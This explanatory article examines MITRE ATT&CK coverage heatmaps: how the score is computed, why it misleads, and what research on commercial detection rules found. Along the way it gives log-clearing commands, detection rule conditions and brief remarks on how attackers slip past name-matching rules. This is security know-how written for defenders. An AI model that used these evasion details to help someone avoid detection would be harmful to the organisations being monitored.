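# Coverage heatmaps of known attack techniques and Goodhart's law

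## What is a coverage heatmap, and how is its score worked out?

A coverage heatmap is a colored grid that shows which known attack techniques a security team can detect. Each cell stands for one technique from a public catalog, usually ATT&CK, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. Cells are green for techniques the team claims to detect and red for those it doesn't, sometimes with shades in between. The coverage score is the percentage of cells that are green. Security teams, software vendors, managers and auditors use this score.

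The score is a proxy for whether the team would notice a real intruder. That is hard to measure, so people count cells instead. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for raising it. Coverage scores are an obvious place to look for this effect, as are tests of AI systems against lists of known failures. How far the law applies to heatmaps depends a good deal on what a team has to do to turn a cell green.

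### Telemetry, rules and alerts

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that continuously monitors an organization's computers and networks for intruders. It works from telemetry, the records of activity that those systems produce. Telemetry includes the programs started on a laptop and their command lines, logins to a server, and changed settings in a cloud service, and there is far too much of it for anyone to read.

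Software checks activity records for signs of an attack before a person does. Virkud, Inam and colleagues describe the two main kinds of product in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software captures and examines activity on individual machines. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects telemetry from many sources in one place. Both rely largely on detection rules, even as vendors add machine learning. A rule is a standing query, written by an analyst, that describes some known attacker behavior. When a record matches the query, the product raises an alert, and someone in the SOC looks at the record and decides whether it matters. If a rule produces too many false positives (alerts raised by harmless activity), the SOC can switch it off or lower its priority.

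Each rule also has descriptive fields, such as a name, an explanation and usually one or more ATT&CK tags. The tags help the analyst who receives an alert understand what it might mean. An alert that an obscure Windows utility has run means little by itself, but a tag linking it to attackers who cover their tracks gives the analyst somewhere to start. The same tags are also counted to grade the whole product.

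### How ATT&CK is built

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalog back to FMX, a monitored part of MITRE's corporate network where researchers began testing ways to detect intruders in 2010. They assumed the attacker was already inside. In periodic exercises, one team imitated real attackers while another hunted for them, and the main measure of success was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer that, both teams needed a list of documented behavior. MITRE drew up the first version for Windows networks in September 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. It added Mac and Linux systems in 2017 and cloud services in 2019.

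Coverage was a question from the beginning, and the FMX researchers answered it by carrying out the attack and checking what the defenders saw. A heatmap drawn from rule tags does not include this step.

The catalog has four levels, and stealing passwords from a Windows machine illustrates all of them. The tactic is the attacker's goal at that stage, here Credential Access. The technique is a general way of reaching the goal, here OS Credential Dumping, which has the identifier T1003. The sub-technique is a narrower version, such as T1003.001, reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The procedure is one concrete use, such as the hacking group APT28 using the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into LSASS. Procedures don't have their own cells on the grid, but appear as examples on the page for the technique or sub-technique.

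Each column of the grid is a tactic, and the cells beneath it are techniques. A sub-technique belongs to exactly one technique, but a technique can serve more than one tactic and then appears in more than one column. For example, an attacker can use Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) both to stay on a machine and to gain higher privileges on it. Counting cells therefore gives a larger total than counting techniques.

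Most entries come from published reports on intrusions by skilled, persistent groups. MITRE also draws on conference talks, blogs, malware samples and outside contributors, and it includes some methods that security researchers have published and that attackers seem likely to adopt. An entry can have many documented examples. The page on clearing Windows event logs, MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), lists 43 procedure examples, from the NotPetya malware to the group Volt Typhoon, nearly all with a reference to a public report. But the catalog is limited by what gets reported, and Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. They try to compensate by accepting circumstantial evidence of some underreported behavior.

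### One rule, one cell

Intruders with administrator rights often clear the event logs, because the logs hold evidence of what they did. Windows ships with a utility for the purpose, and the command `wevtutil cl security` empties the security log. Virkud and colleagues reprint a rule for catching this from Carbon Black, a commercial EDR product. It has four conditions:

1. The program is `wevtutil.exe`.
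2. The command line contains a term beginning with `cl`.
3. The command line does not contain a term beginning with `clicktorun`.
4. The command line does not refer to a particular AnyConnect log file.

The last two conditions filter out common legitimate cases. If an intruder types the command, the sensor on the machine records that the program started, the record meets all four conditions, and the SOC receives an alert.

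The rule's maintainer has tagged it T1070, Indicator Removal. Analysts typically assign such tags by hand, using their own judgment. Software that draws a heatmap from tags reads the tag, turns the T1070 cell green and adds one to the count of covered techniques. It does this even if the rule has never raised an alert and nobody has run the command to see whether it would.

*Windows Event Logs Cleared*, an older version of a rule from the software company Elastic, detects the same behavior differently. Every five minutes it searches the last nine minutes of telemetry for an event recording that a log was cleared, whichever tool the intruder used. Elastic tagged the rule T1070 and the more specific T1070.001. A team that runs both rules has two chances to catch the intruder, but its heatmap still shows one green T1070 cell. MITRE grades its published rules more finely. *CAR-2021-01-003*, a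 MITRE rule for log clearing with `wevtutil`, lists its coverage as "Low", which a two-color heatmap shows as green.

Written out, the score is

$$\text{coverage score} = \frac{\text{techniques with at least one rule}}{\text{all techniques in the catalog}}$$

Virkud and colleagues applied this formula to three commercial products in October 2022 and got scores of around one half. The formula gives every technique the same weight, however common or damaging it is, and gives no credit for more than one rule per technique. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules for each technique and sub-technique in four public collections, which together held 223 rules for malicious use of PowerShell, 19 for clearing Windows event logs and none for smuggling data out over Bluetooth. If a team adopted all four collections and scored itself by sub-technique, a first Bluetooth rule would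 add as much to its score as all 223 PowerShell rules do together, while a 224th PowerShell rule would add nothing.

### Drawing the grid

MITRE provides a free tool for coloring the grid, called the ATT&CK Navigator. MITRE's *ATT&CK Data & Tools* describes it as a web-based tool for annotating and exploring the catalog. People were already annotating the grid in Excel, and MITRE deliberately kept the Navigator simple and generic. Users can color a cell, add a comment or give it a number, then save the result as a "layer", a small text file that lists technique identifiers with their colors and notes.

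Whoever makes a Navigator layer decides what green or any other color means, and the Navigator does not check it. For example, MITRE's layer *April 2026 Mobile Updates* (2026) colors a technique pale purple to show that its catalog entry had a minor revision. That layer has nothing to do with defense, yet it has the same format as a coverage heatmap.

Layers are more useful when combined. The practitioner's guide *Gap Analysis with MITRE Navigator* suggests making one layer from the rules in a team's SIEM and another from the techniques of an attacker group that the team is tracking, then overlaying them. Techniques that the group uses but the team has no rule for are candidates for the next piece of work, and the team can find them without calculating a percentage.

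### Choosing the denominator

There are several ways to count "all techniques in the catalog." For example, a small catalog might have 10 techniques divided into 40 sub-techniques, and a team's 12 rules might touch 8 of the techniques and 10 of the sub-techniques.

| What the team counts | Covered | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Sub-techniques | 10 | 40 | 25% |
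| Both together | 18 | 50 | 36% |
| Techniques, leaving out two that it considers irrelevant | 8 | 8 | 100% |

The rules are the same in every row, and no row contains an arithmetical mistake.

The gap between the first two rows also appears in real data. The four collections in MITRE's comparison had 62 rules for Process Injection (T1055), a technique in which an attacker runs code inside another program's process. A heatmap scored by technique would therefore color its cell fully green. But eight of the twelve sub-techniques listed in the comparison had no rule in any collection.

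Scoring by sub-technique is stricter, but it only works if the tags are specific enough. Virkud and colleagues left sub-techniques out of their study because the products they examined did not commonly tag rules at that level. A rule tagged only T1070 might detect event-log clearing or something quite different under the same technique, and the tag does not show which.

An organization can reasonably leave some techniques out of its score. A company without cloud services gains little from rules about attacks on them, and MITRE labels each technique with the platforms it applies to so that users can filter the grid. MITRE also keeps separate grids for mobile devices and industrial control systems. But percentages aren't comparable when two organizations filter differently, or when one organization shortens its list from one quarter to the next, so comparing scores requires knowing which techniques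 each denominator includes.

### When the catalog changes

The denominator also changes as MITRE updates the catalog. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) point out in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that these updates come twice a year, while tools that use the catalog usually stay tied to the version that was current when they were built.

Some of the changes have been large. In 2019 the main grid, Enterprise, which covers business networks, had 244 techniques. The following year MITRE introduced sub-techniques, partly to bring the number of techniques down to a manageable level. Remote Desktop Protocol, a way of controlling a Windows machine remotely, and Windows Admin Shares, which attackers use to reach other machines through shared folders, had been separate techniques. Both became sub-techniques of Remote Services. A team with a rule for the first but not the second would have gone from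 one green cell and one red cell to a single green cell.

By version 11, the one Virkud and colleagues used, there were 191 techniques. MITRE released version 20, the current one, on October 13, 2026, and its Enterprise grid has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. A team with rules for 100 techniques would have scored 52% against version 11 but would score 44% against version 20, even if all its tags had survived the changes in between. In version 20, a first rule for an uncovered technique raises the score by 0.44 of a percentage point.

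Not every tag survived. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes version 19, which came out on April 28 and split the tactic Defense Evasion in two. Stealth covers avoiding notice and keeps the old identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment covers disabling or breaking defenses and has a new identifier, TA0112. A smaller number of techniques moved to tactics other than these two.

Log clearing was among the behaviors that moved. MITRE used to list it under Defense Evasion as T1070.001, a sub-technique of *Indicator Removal*. It is now T1685.005, a sub-technique of *Disable or Modify Tools*. The Carbon Black rule would still catch the same command, but its T1070 tag refers to an entry that no longer includes log clearing.

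The effect on a heatmap then depends on the product. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, the company updates the tags on its own rules automatically, but customers have to correct the rules they wrote themselves. Until they do, a rule with a retired technique or tactic does not appear on Elastic's coverage grid, though it can still raise alerts. Comparing periods is also harder because each alert keeps the tag it was created with. A search for TA0005 can return older alerts where the tag meant Defense Evasion along with newer ones where it means Stealth.

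Other products are further behind. In a post on a Palo Alto Networks user forum, *Cortex XDR MITRE ATT&CK v16*, a customer complained that the company's detection product still used the October 2024 version of the catalog when MITRE had reached version 19. Two vendors can therefore report their percentages honestly but base them on different lists.

### Who uses heatmaps, and what MITRE advises

Security teams use heatmaps to find gaps and decide which rules to write next. Managers use them when buying tools, which MITRE encourages up to a point. Strom and colleagues' account of ATT&CK's design lists uses that include comparing products before a purchase and judging how capable a SOC is, with ATT&CK as "one measurement". Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to evaluate the products they had deployed. Consultants audit their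 clients' coverage, and insurers may come to consider it when setting premiums.

Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that had cited ATT&CK in marketing material, 12 of them using results from ATT&CK Evaluations, a program of public product tests. The former MITRE engineer who created those tests recalls in Security Boulevard's *Turning Up the Heat on ATT&CK Heatmaps to Address Residual Risk* (2025) that one purpose was "to keep marketing teams honest". A vendor or manager who benefits from a high coverage score has less reason than a security team to check what it is based on.

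MITRE's starter guide, *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (Strom, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), advises small teams not to begin with a full heatmap, because that is more likely to burn them out than to help. Its chapter on assessments, which dates from 2019, suggests that they pick one technique and work out which of three situations they are in: existing rules will probably detect it, the right telemetry is coming in but no rule uses it, or the telemetry is missing. In the second case the team has to write a rule, and in the third it has to start collecting the data before it can write one.

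For larger teams, the guide replaces yes and no with low, some or high confidence that a technique will trigger an alert. It suggests making a heatmap for each tool, based on where the tool runs, what data it can access and how it detects things, then a combined map showing the highest coverage any tool achieves for each technique. Taking the highest value is convenient but can overstate coverage. If a good tool runs on a tenth of a company's machines and a poor one runs on the rest, the combined map can show high confidence for the whole company. The guide describes the aim as a general picture of what the team can detect. For more accuracy, it recommends adversary emulation, which means carrying out realistic attacker behavior against one's own systems. It also recommends repeating these exercises periodically, since network changes can disable a defense that passed an earlier test without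 anyone noticing.

Strom and colleagues at MITRE call coverage of every technique "unrealistic" and write that ATT&CK is not a checklist. Their example is `ipconfig.exe`, a small Windows program that displays network settings. ATT&CK includes it because attackers run it to learn where they are, but support staff also run it all day. An alert every time would overwhelm the SOC with false positives, so keeping a record that an analyst can consult later may be enough coverage. A heatmap that counts only alerting rules shows this sensible decision as a gap, and the easiest way to close the gap is to add an unwanted rule.

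The same document, in its March 2020 revision, leaves each organization to define coverage, including whether collecting the relevant data is enough or an alert is necessary, whether one rule is enough or three, and whether the rules must have been tested. In *Beyond the Heatmap* (September 2026), Feffer, the detection engineering lead at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, credited heatmaps with showing where a team has mapped its rules, but still asked what "covered" means.

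## What does it mean to say that a technique is covered?

A green cell usually means that the team has a rule that may detect an intruder who uses the technique in one particular way, on machines that send the right telemetry. One technique can include dozens of procedures that leave quite different records. Most people would read the cell more broadly, as a promise that the team will notice any intruder who uses the technique.

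MITRE's design document for ATT&CK acknowledges that a rule may detect only some of the procedures within a technique. For example, a rule that looks for `ipconfig.exe` misses an intruder who gets the same network settings from the PowerShell command `Get-NetIPConfiguration`. MITRE considers it unrealistic to expect coverage of every procedure, because attackers keep changing their methods. It does expect anyone who maps rules to ATT&CK to be able to explain which procedures those rules cover, but a colored cell cannot include that explanation.

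### Valid accounts (T1078)

An intruder who has someone's working password can log in. MITRE's catalog entry for this, *Valid Accounts* (2017, last revised May 2026), has four sub-techniques and applies to ten platforms, including Windows, cloud services and network devices. Its examples have little in common beyond the use of a real account. The hacking group APT28 entered corporate networks through devices such as phones and printers that still had their default passwords. APT39 used stolen credentials to get into webmail. LAPSUS$ used session tokens, which let a user stay logged in without entering the password again. Salt Typhoon logged in to Cisco network devices after cracking passwords stored in their configuration files.

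Suppose a team's heatmap shows T1078 (Valid Accounts) in green because the team has one rule for it. The rule raises an alert when the same account logs in from two distant places within a short time. It searches the records of the company's identity provider, the service that handles logins for many of its applications. It should catch an intruder abroad who uses an employee's password while the employee is at work. It will miss other uses of the same technique, such as an intruder who connects through a computer near the employee's office, or one who logs in directly to a printer or router, where the login never reaches the identity provider. It will probably also miss someone who takes over the dormant account of a former employee, since there is no second login to compare.

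A better rule would not solve the problem, because no single log records all these logins. MITRE's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms* (2025) suggests five separate rules, for Windows, Linux, macOS, identity providers and containers (the isolated packages in which much cloud software runs). None of them mentions network devices such as the ones Salt Typhoon used. The rules also depend on context, because a login with the correct password looks normal. One suggested setting flags logins outside working hours (for example, 9 a.m. to 6 p.m.), so it would miss an intruder who logs in at 10 a.m.

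### Clipboard data (T1115)

This technique is much narrower. An attacker collects whatever a user has copied, which may well be a password. The technique has no sub-techniques, so scoring by sub-technique makes no difference. For Windows, MITRE's *Clipboard Data* (2017) mentions two commands an attacker might use, `clip.exe` and `Get-Clipboard`.

*Data Copied To Clipboard Via Clip.EXE* (frack113, 2021) is a rule for the first command, written in Sigma, an open format for rules that teams can convert for different products. It matches every time `clip.exe` runs. According to Microsoft, the program sends text to the clipboard, so an intruder who wanted to read what somebody else had copied would need another method. A team that adopts only this rule gets a green T1115 cell without detecting any reading of the clipboard.

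The PowerShell command `Get-Clipboard` reads the clipboard. Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM, has a rule called *Windows ClipBoard Data via Get-ClipBoard* that searches PowerShell logs for that text. The rule ships switched off, so a team has to enable both the rule and the PowerShell logging it depends on. By default, a match only adds a risk event to the SIEM's records, without directly raising an alert.

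Some malware uses neither command. Astaroth and Attor, both listed as examples in MITRE's entry, call the Windows functions `OpenClipboard` and `GetClipboardData` directly, so neither rule would catch them. Even MITRE's recommended detection, *Clipboard Data Access with Anomalous Context* (2025), mainly looks for clipboard utilities, with different ones for Windows, macOS and Linux.

The practitioner's blog post *Difficult Conversations* (2026), subtitled "Your Detection Coverage Map Is a Lie", uses this technique as its example of a box that is absurd to check. It argues that real coverage would require logging function calls on all three operating systems, which would slow machines down and produce more noise than most organizations could process. That is somewhat too strong, because a commercial rule, Palo Alto Networks' *Uncommon GetClipboardData API function invocation of a possible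 information stealer*, does flag programs that unexpectedly call the Windows function. But the rule needs an extended data-collection feature, and the company rates its alerts as only informational.

Monitoring for this technique also intrudes on privacy. Sysmon, a free Windows monitoring tool from Microsoft, has an option to save text that programs put on the clipboard. *Clipboard Capture*, a guide to the option, warns that it will collect passwords and private messages, and advises against using it on ordinary workstations. The option also records only writes to the clipboard, so it misses a program that reads what is already there. A company could reasonably leave most of this technique undetected.

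### Five objections to the map

*Difficult Conversations* gives five reasons for calling yes-or-no coverage "wrong by construction" and treats each as sufficient by itself. Two of them, technique variation and overly broad categories, are valid objections to any yes-or-no map. The other three concern defenses outside the team's rules, differences between machines, and decaying visibility. Better data could correct much of the error these three cause.

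The post lists insider misuse, purchased credentials and token theft among the behaviors grouped under T1078, so a single yes or no cannot show which of them a rule catches. It helps to divide the cell by sub-technique or, as Feffer proposes, to count distinct implementations. Neither method can account for every variation, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to carry out a technique.

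Broad categories are largely the same problem on a larger scale, though the post calls its five objections independent. Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) includes an enormous range of ordinary computer use. Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?* (2026) calls a claim to cover it "virtually meaningless" unless the claimant specifies what it means, such as whether the rule can tell attackers from administrators. Breadth also adds to the problem of false positives. When most of the activity in a category is harmless, each further rule produces more of them, so a team that tries to fill in the rest of the cell may become worse at noticing intruders. Red Canary, a security company, advises teams not to spend time measuring the unknowns within each technique. Teams can instead tell managers which part of a gap they have closed and which related part they are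 working on.

A map drawn only from the team's own rules can also make the defense look weaker than it is. It leaves out firewalls, email filters and EDR products, which may all stop attacks using logic that the vendor updated that morning. The team may then waste time duplicating protection it already has. MITRE's suggestion of combining a map for each tool solves part of this problem, but testing is still necessary because customers usually cannot read a vendor's rules, which may change at any time.

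Differences between machines are easier to handle. A rule that works on Windows laptops does nothing for an unmanaged Linux server or a contractor's computer, so a single map for the whole company doesn't show which machines are covered. Separate maps would be more accurate. NVISO's *DeTT&CT* (2022) describes a framework from the Dutch bank Rabobank that separates platforms and data sources, and scores them on several levels instead of two.

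Visibility declines when a log forwarder stops, a network change moves machines out of monitoring, or an EDR agent fails after an update. A printed map can't keep up with these changes, but it can include the date of the last successful test. Jon Baker, who wrote the Security Boulevard article, recommends treating coverage without a recent test as unknown. He formerly oversaw MITRE's product tests and now works for AttackIQ, which sells security testing. His recommendation adds a third color to the map and a lot of permanent work, but it doesn't change the grid.

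### When the telemetry is missing

The post's best point may be separate from the five. It argues that missing telemetry "produces silence" rather than a red square, even when teams try to be more honest by marking their gaps in red.

This is not literally true of a map of the whole catalog, where a technique without a rule has a red cell whether or not the logs exist. But the red cell does not show whether the team lacks only a rule or the telemetry as well.

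The map stops showing that telemetry is missing once somebody adds a rule. If a team switches on Splunk's clipboard rule but forgets to enable PowerShell logging, the rule searches every hour for records that no machine is producing. It finds nothing, just as it would if there were no intruders, and the T1115 cell stays green. Similarly, one working rule for Windows can hide a complete lack of Linux telemetry.

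This seems to be common. A practitioner with almost 20 years in the field, writing for the training organization SANS, says the pattern they see most consistently includes teams writing rules for log sources that lack the necessary fields. A SANS scorecard based on DeTT&CT therefore rates data source quality, telemetry visibility and detection rule coverage separately. A team that filled it in honestly would find that its clipboard rule had no data to search.

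### Single actions and sequences

*The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, objects to checking off techniques even when the telemetry is complete. It argues that a single action is almost never enough to show that a program is malicious, because the system's designers would have left out or later removed any operation that had no legitimate use. Intruders give themselves away through a sequence of actions that together serve some goal. On this view, a team that can detect one technique has shown only that an analyst could find the activity in the records during an investigation.

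MITRE's suggested clipboard detection for Linux is hard to represent on a grid of techniques. Users run `xclip`, a clipboard utility, for many reasons. It is more suspicious when a program outside any user's terminal session runs `xclip`, compresses the result and sends it to another computer. A rule for the whole sequence would be more useful than a rule for `xclip` alone. But if the rule's author tags it with the techniques for clipboard theft, compression and exfiltration, three cells turn green, even though the rule would miss any one of those actions performed alone.

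Forrester allows for exceptions, such as records that point to an attack almost by themselves because they contain the name of a tool that only attackers use. Forrester suggests that a team would do better to claim detection of a particular tool used by a group known to target the team's industry. That claim is honest and easy to check, but it holds only until the group changes tools.

### Why one successful test proves little

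A team can try to find out what a rule covers by carrying out the technique and waiting for an alert. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, explains in *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) why one test is not enough.

Atkinson's example is session enumeration, in which an intruder asks a Windows machine which users are connected to it, often to find where an administrator is logged in. `Get-NetSession`, from the PowerView toolkit, does this with a PowerShell script. `get-netsession`, from the company TrustedSec, uses compiled code that runs inside the attacker's existing malware. Both call the same Windows function, which sends the remote request `NetrSessionEnum`.

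Atkinson compares two public Sigma rules. One searches PowerShell logs for the text "Get-NetSession". The other relies on an add-on called RPC Firewall, which records remote requests, and matches any use of `NetrSessionEnum`. If the necessary telemetry is available for both, the results are:

| Rule | PowerShell script | Compiled tool |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the tool's name in PowerShell logs | Alert | No alert |
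| Matches the underlying request | Alert | Alert |

An attacker can defeat the name rule by renaming the function. Evading the request rule is much harder, because the request is how the tool gets its answer. The name rule is tagged as PowerShell (T1059.001) and the request rule as System Owner/User Discovery (T1033), so they appear in different cells.

Now suppose a tester runs only the PowerShell script against a commercial product and gets an alert, but cannot see which kind of rule produced it. If there was a 20% chance beforehand that the product's rule matched the request and an 80% chance that it matched the name, those chances stay the same, because either rule would have raised the alert. Running the compiled tool as well distinguishes the two. If that test also raises an alert, but from a different rule, Atkinson advises assuming that each rule depends on its own tool until further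 tests show otherwise.

Atkinson calls the first test "as good as meaningless", which is fair as a judgment of how far the result generalizes. The problem is worst for products whose logic is secret, since a team that can read its own rule has less need to guess. But a single test does check that the telemetry is arriving and that the rule works today. A failed test is more informative, because it reveals at least one procedure that the defense misses.

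NetSPI, a company that sells security testing, raises a similar objection to vendors who announce complete coverage after MITRE's product tests. It argues that detecting one procedure does not amount to covering the technique. One detection can even be counted more than once, because a single procedure may belong to several techniques. NetSPI's example is a command that changes one Windows Registry setting and falls under both Hijack Execution Flow and Modify Registry.

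NetSPI recommends testing many procedures for each technique and recording whether the system logged each one, whether a rule matched, whether an alert reached an analyst and whether anyone responded. ATT&CK had 188 techniques and 379 sub-techniques when NetSPI was writing, so testing even one procedure for each would have taken 567 tests. NetSPI has a commercial interest in recommending more tests, but its objection to generalizing from one procedure is valid either way.

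### What a map can still show

If no tool has a rule for a technique, the team should not expect an alert for it, whichever procedure the intruder uses. A single rule doesn't support such a general prediction, because it may detect some procedures and miss others. This is why Baker can write in Security Boulevard that red and green heatmaps "show gaps reasonably well", despite thinking that they reveal little about effectiveness.

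The gaps are reliable only if the map includes every tool and the tags are current. A red cell also doesn't show whether an attack would succeed. Baker points out that a company very good at stopping intruders from moving between machines may block whole groups of techniques without writing a rule for each.

Green cells need more explanation. Cisco's *MITRE ATT&CK® Coverage Map* warns users that visibility into a technique does not ensure detection of every occurrence. This is true, but it applies equally to every cell, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to trust. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's older mapping of Microsoft's Azure Sentinel is more useful. Its entry for clipboard data notes that one query can detect the attack toolkit Empire but "does not address other procedures or platforms".

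A fuller entry for a hypothetical company might read, "We detect `Get-Clipboard` in PowerShell on Windows laptops, and logging is enabled on 80% of them. We last tested this on November 3. It misses direct function calls, and we have no detection for macOS or Linux." A manager could use this to decide what to fix, but there is no obvious way to combine it with 226 similar entries into a percentage.

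*Difficult Conversations* also accepts the map if the team fills it in with results from software that continuously runs simulated attacks against its real defenses. That would deal with outdated rules and missing telemetry. But if the software always tests a given technique with the same procedure, Atkinson's objection still applies, and the team will only know whether it can detect that procedure.

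## What did researchers find in the rules behind the percentages?

Most vendors keep their rules secret, so a team that buys a product, unlike one that writes its own rules, usually can't check what each green cell is based on. Virkud and colleagues at the University of Illinois therefore studied three commercial products whose rules they could read. Splunk and Elastic publish theirs, and Carbon Black let the researchers use the rules it shows customers. They also included Sigma, whose rules come from hundreds of contributors.

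The team copied all four rule sets in October 2022, discarded rules without ATT&CK tags and compared the rest with the 191 techniques then in the catalog. The paper came out at the 2024 USENIX Security conference, but its percentages describe the products as they were in October 2022.

| Rule set | Tagged rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage score | Score counting only rules rated high or critical |
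|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (by severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (by risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (by risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (by criticality) |

Among the commercial products, having more rules made little difference to the score. Elastic had about half as many rules as Splunk but covered only eight fewer techniques. Rules were concentrated on a few popular techniques. Carbon Black, for example, had 142 rules for System Binary Proxy Execution (T1218), in which an attacker gets a trusted Windows program to run malicious code. For between 10% and 13% of the techniques in the catalog, each product had only one rule.

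The three products also concentrated on similar techniques. The researchers ranked techniques by their share of each product's rules, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. Together the products covered 138 techniques, or 72% of the catalog.

The three products agreed much less under Impact, the tactic for destroying or disrupting systems. Of its 13 techniques, 12 had a rule in at least one product, but only one had a rule in all three. A company that merged the three maps would see an almost completely green column, even though only one or two products had rules for most of those techniques.

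### Counting only the high-risk rules

Vendors rate their rules so that analysts know which alerts to read first. Confidence is the likelihood that an alert means a real attack, severity is the damage the attack could do, and risk combines the two. Virkud and colleagues sorted the scores into bands from low to critical and recalculated coverage without the lower bands. Leaving out low-risk rules reduced Splunk's coverage from 52% to 43% and Elastic's from 48% to 42%. Leaving out medium-risk rules as well reduced Splunk's to 25% and Elastic's to 26%.

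One low-risk Splunk rule matches any use of `curl` or `wget`, two common programs for downloading files. Splunk gives it a confidence of 10 out of 100 and a risk score of 1. Splunk tags the rule with Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), the technique of bringing attack tools onto a machine, so it would turn that technique's heatmap cell green even if Splunk had no other rule for it.

Virkud and colleagues conclude that low-risk rules inflate coverage, which is right if a manager takes a green cell to mean that somebody will respond to the alert. But the ratings are the vendors' own opinions, and a low-risk rule can still help an analyst who is already investigating a machine. The size of the drop also depends on which rating the filter uses. If it keeps Splunk's high-confidence rules, whatever their risk, coverage falls only to 46%. Splunk therefore has a high-confidence rule for most of its green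 cells, but for about half of them it has no rule that it would put near the top of an analyst's queue.

### The 53 techniques without a commercial rule

None of the three commercial products had a rule for the remaining 53 techniques. Three of the researchers read MITRE's description of each technique and its advice on detection, then agreed on the likely reasons it had no rule, sometimes more than one per technique.

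| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effective detection method | 21 | Execution Guardrails (T1480): malware runs only in the environment the attacker intended |
| Aimed at systems other than endpoints | 13 | Compromise Infrastructure (T1584) |
| Depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) |
| MITRE's detection advice is too vague | 9 | Data from Configuration Repository (T1602) |
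| Happens on third-party platforms | 8 | Gather Victim Org Information (T1591), for example from social media |
| Requires tracing a chain of events | 4 | Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure (T1578) |
| Happens in hardware or firmware | 3 | Hardware Additions (T1200) |
| Involves removable media | 3 | Data from Removable Media (T1025) |
| Depends on human behavior | 1 | Phishing for Information (T1598) |
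| Unknown | 2 | Browser Information Discovery (T1217) |

MITRE warns that its suggested detection is ineffective for 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row. The researchers judged the suggested detections for the other seven ineffective too. One of these is Search Victim-Owned Websites (T1594), in which the attacker reads a company's website for information to use in the attack. To detect this, MITRE suggests looking for suspicious network traffic.

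A vendor could raise its score by half a percentage point by writing a rule to detect attackers reading a target's website. But these attackers look much like customers or job applicants, so nearly all the alerts would be false positives, and analysts could become slower to notice an intruder whom another rule had already detected. The vendor could avoid the false positives by making the rule so narrow that it hardly ever matched, but then the green cell on the heatmap would represent very little protection.

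This argument doesn't apply to all 53 techniques. A company can cover attacks on cloud servers with a dedicated product and leave them out of the score for its endpoint software. The lack of a commercial rule also doesn't prove that a useful one is impossible, and some gaps may be easier to fill than they seem. Sigma had rules for 151 techniques, 13 more than the three products combined, so its contributors must have written rules for at least 13 of the 53. Those rules may be poor, though. Virkud and colleagues reported Sigma separately because they doubted that its quality control was uniform.

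Vendors left some cells empty even though they had a financial reason to fill them all. Virkud and colleagues doubt that the gaps were due to negligence, and take them as evidence that large parts of ATT&CK are unsuitable for endpoint rules. The gaps also suggest that rule writers in 2022 were not simply trying to maximize the score.

### The same activity in different cells

The researchers then checked whether products tag the same threat with the same techniques. They searched the rules' descriptions for named malware, attacker groups and software vulnerabilities, and found 37 that appeared in at least two of the three commercial products. For 19 of these threats, no two products had any technique tags in common. The tags matched completely for only one threat. Across all 37 threats, 37 of 296 tags matched. For the hacking group FIN7, the products used 14 different technique tags in total,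 and none matched.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement. FIN7 does many things, so a product that looks for its malware and another that looks for its network traffic ought to use different tags. Rules that match the same activity are better evidence. Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for certain command-line options of `nslookup`, a program that looks up internet addresses. The two rules matched the same options, except that Splunk's included one more.

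Elastic tagged its rule as Application Layer Protocol (T1071), under the tactic Command and Control, while Splunk tagged its rule as Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), under Exfiltration. From the same record, an analyst using Elastic might think an intruder was trying to control the machine, while one using Splunk might think the intruder was stealing data.

In another case, one command associated with the attack toolkit Meterpreter would trigger a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic tagged their rules "Access Token Manipulation", while Splunk tagged its rule with two techniques, "Command and Scripting Interpreter" and "Create or Modify System Process". Virkud and colleagues consider both choices sensible because ATT&CK's categories overlap.

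Reasonable tags can still lead to a bad purchase. Suppose a company's only rule for either technique is Elastic's `nslookup` rule, so its coverage map shows T1071 in green and T1048 in red. If the company buys Splunk on a consultant's advice to fill the gap, the T1048 cell turns green, but the company has paid for almost exactly the detection it already had.

### How the vendor and MITRE responded

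Virkud and colleagues contacted the vendors about their findings and spoke to one, which they do not name. Its technical and marketing staff were "excited" about the study and already knew that a high coverage score could conflict with effective monitoring. The marketing staff hoped the findings would offset the emphasis on coverage in industry reports such as Gartner's Magic Quadrant. Hearing this from a marketing department is encouraging, but one vendor that agreed to talk may not be typical.

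MITRE staff also knew of misunderstandings about the catalog. One staff member argued that inconsistent tags might not be a problem and that the diversity could even be good. Virkud and colleagues accept this when an experienced analyst uses the tags to understand an alert, but they object to counting the tags.

A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often relied on advertised ATT&CK coverage to choose a product, and took 90% coverage to mean that they were "90% secure".

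Virkud and colleagues don't think counting procedures would produce a sound score either, because the catalog includes only procedures from verified incidents. They recommend that practitioners share information about which rules produce false positives, and that MITRE do more to explain how people should and shouldn't use the catalog.

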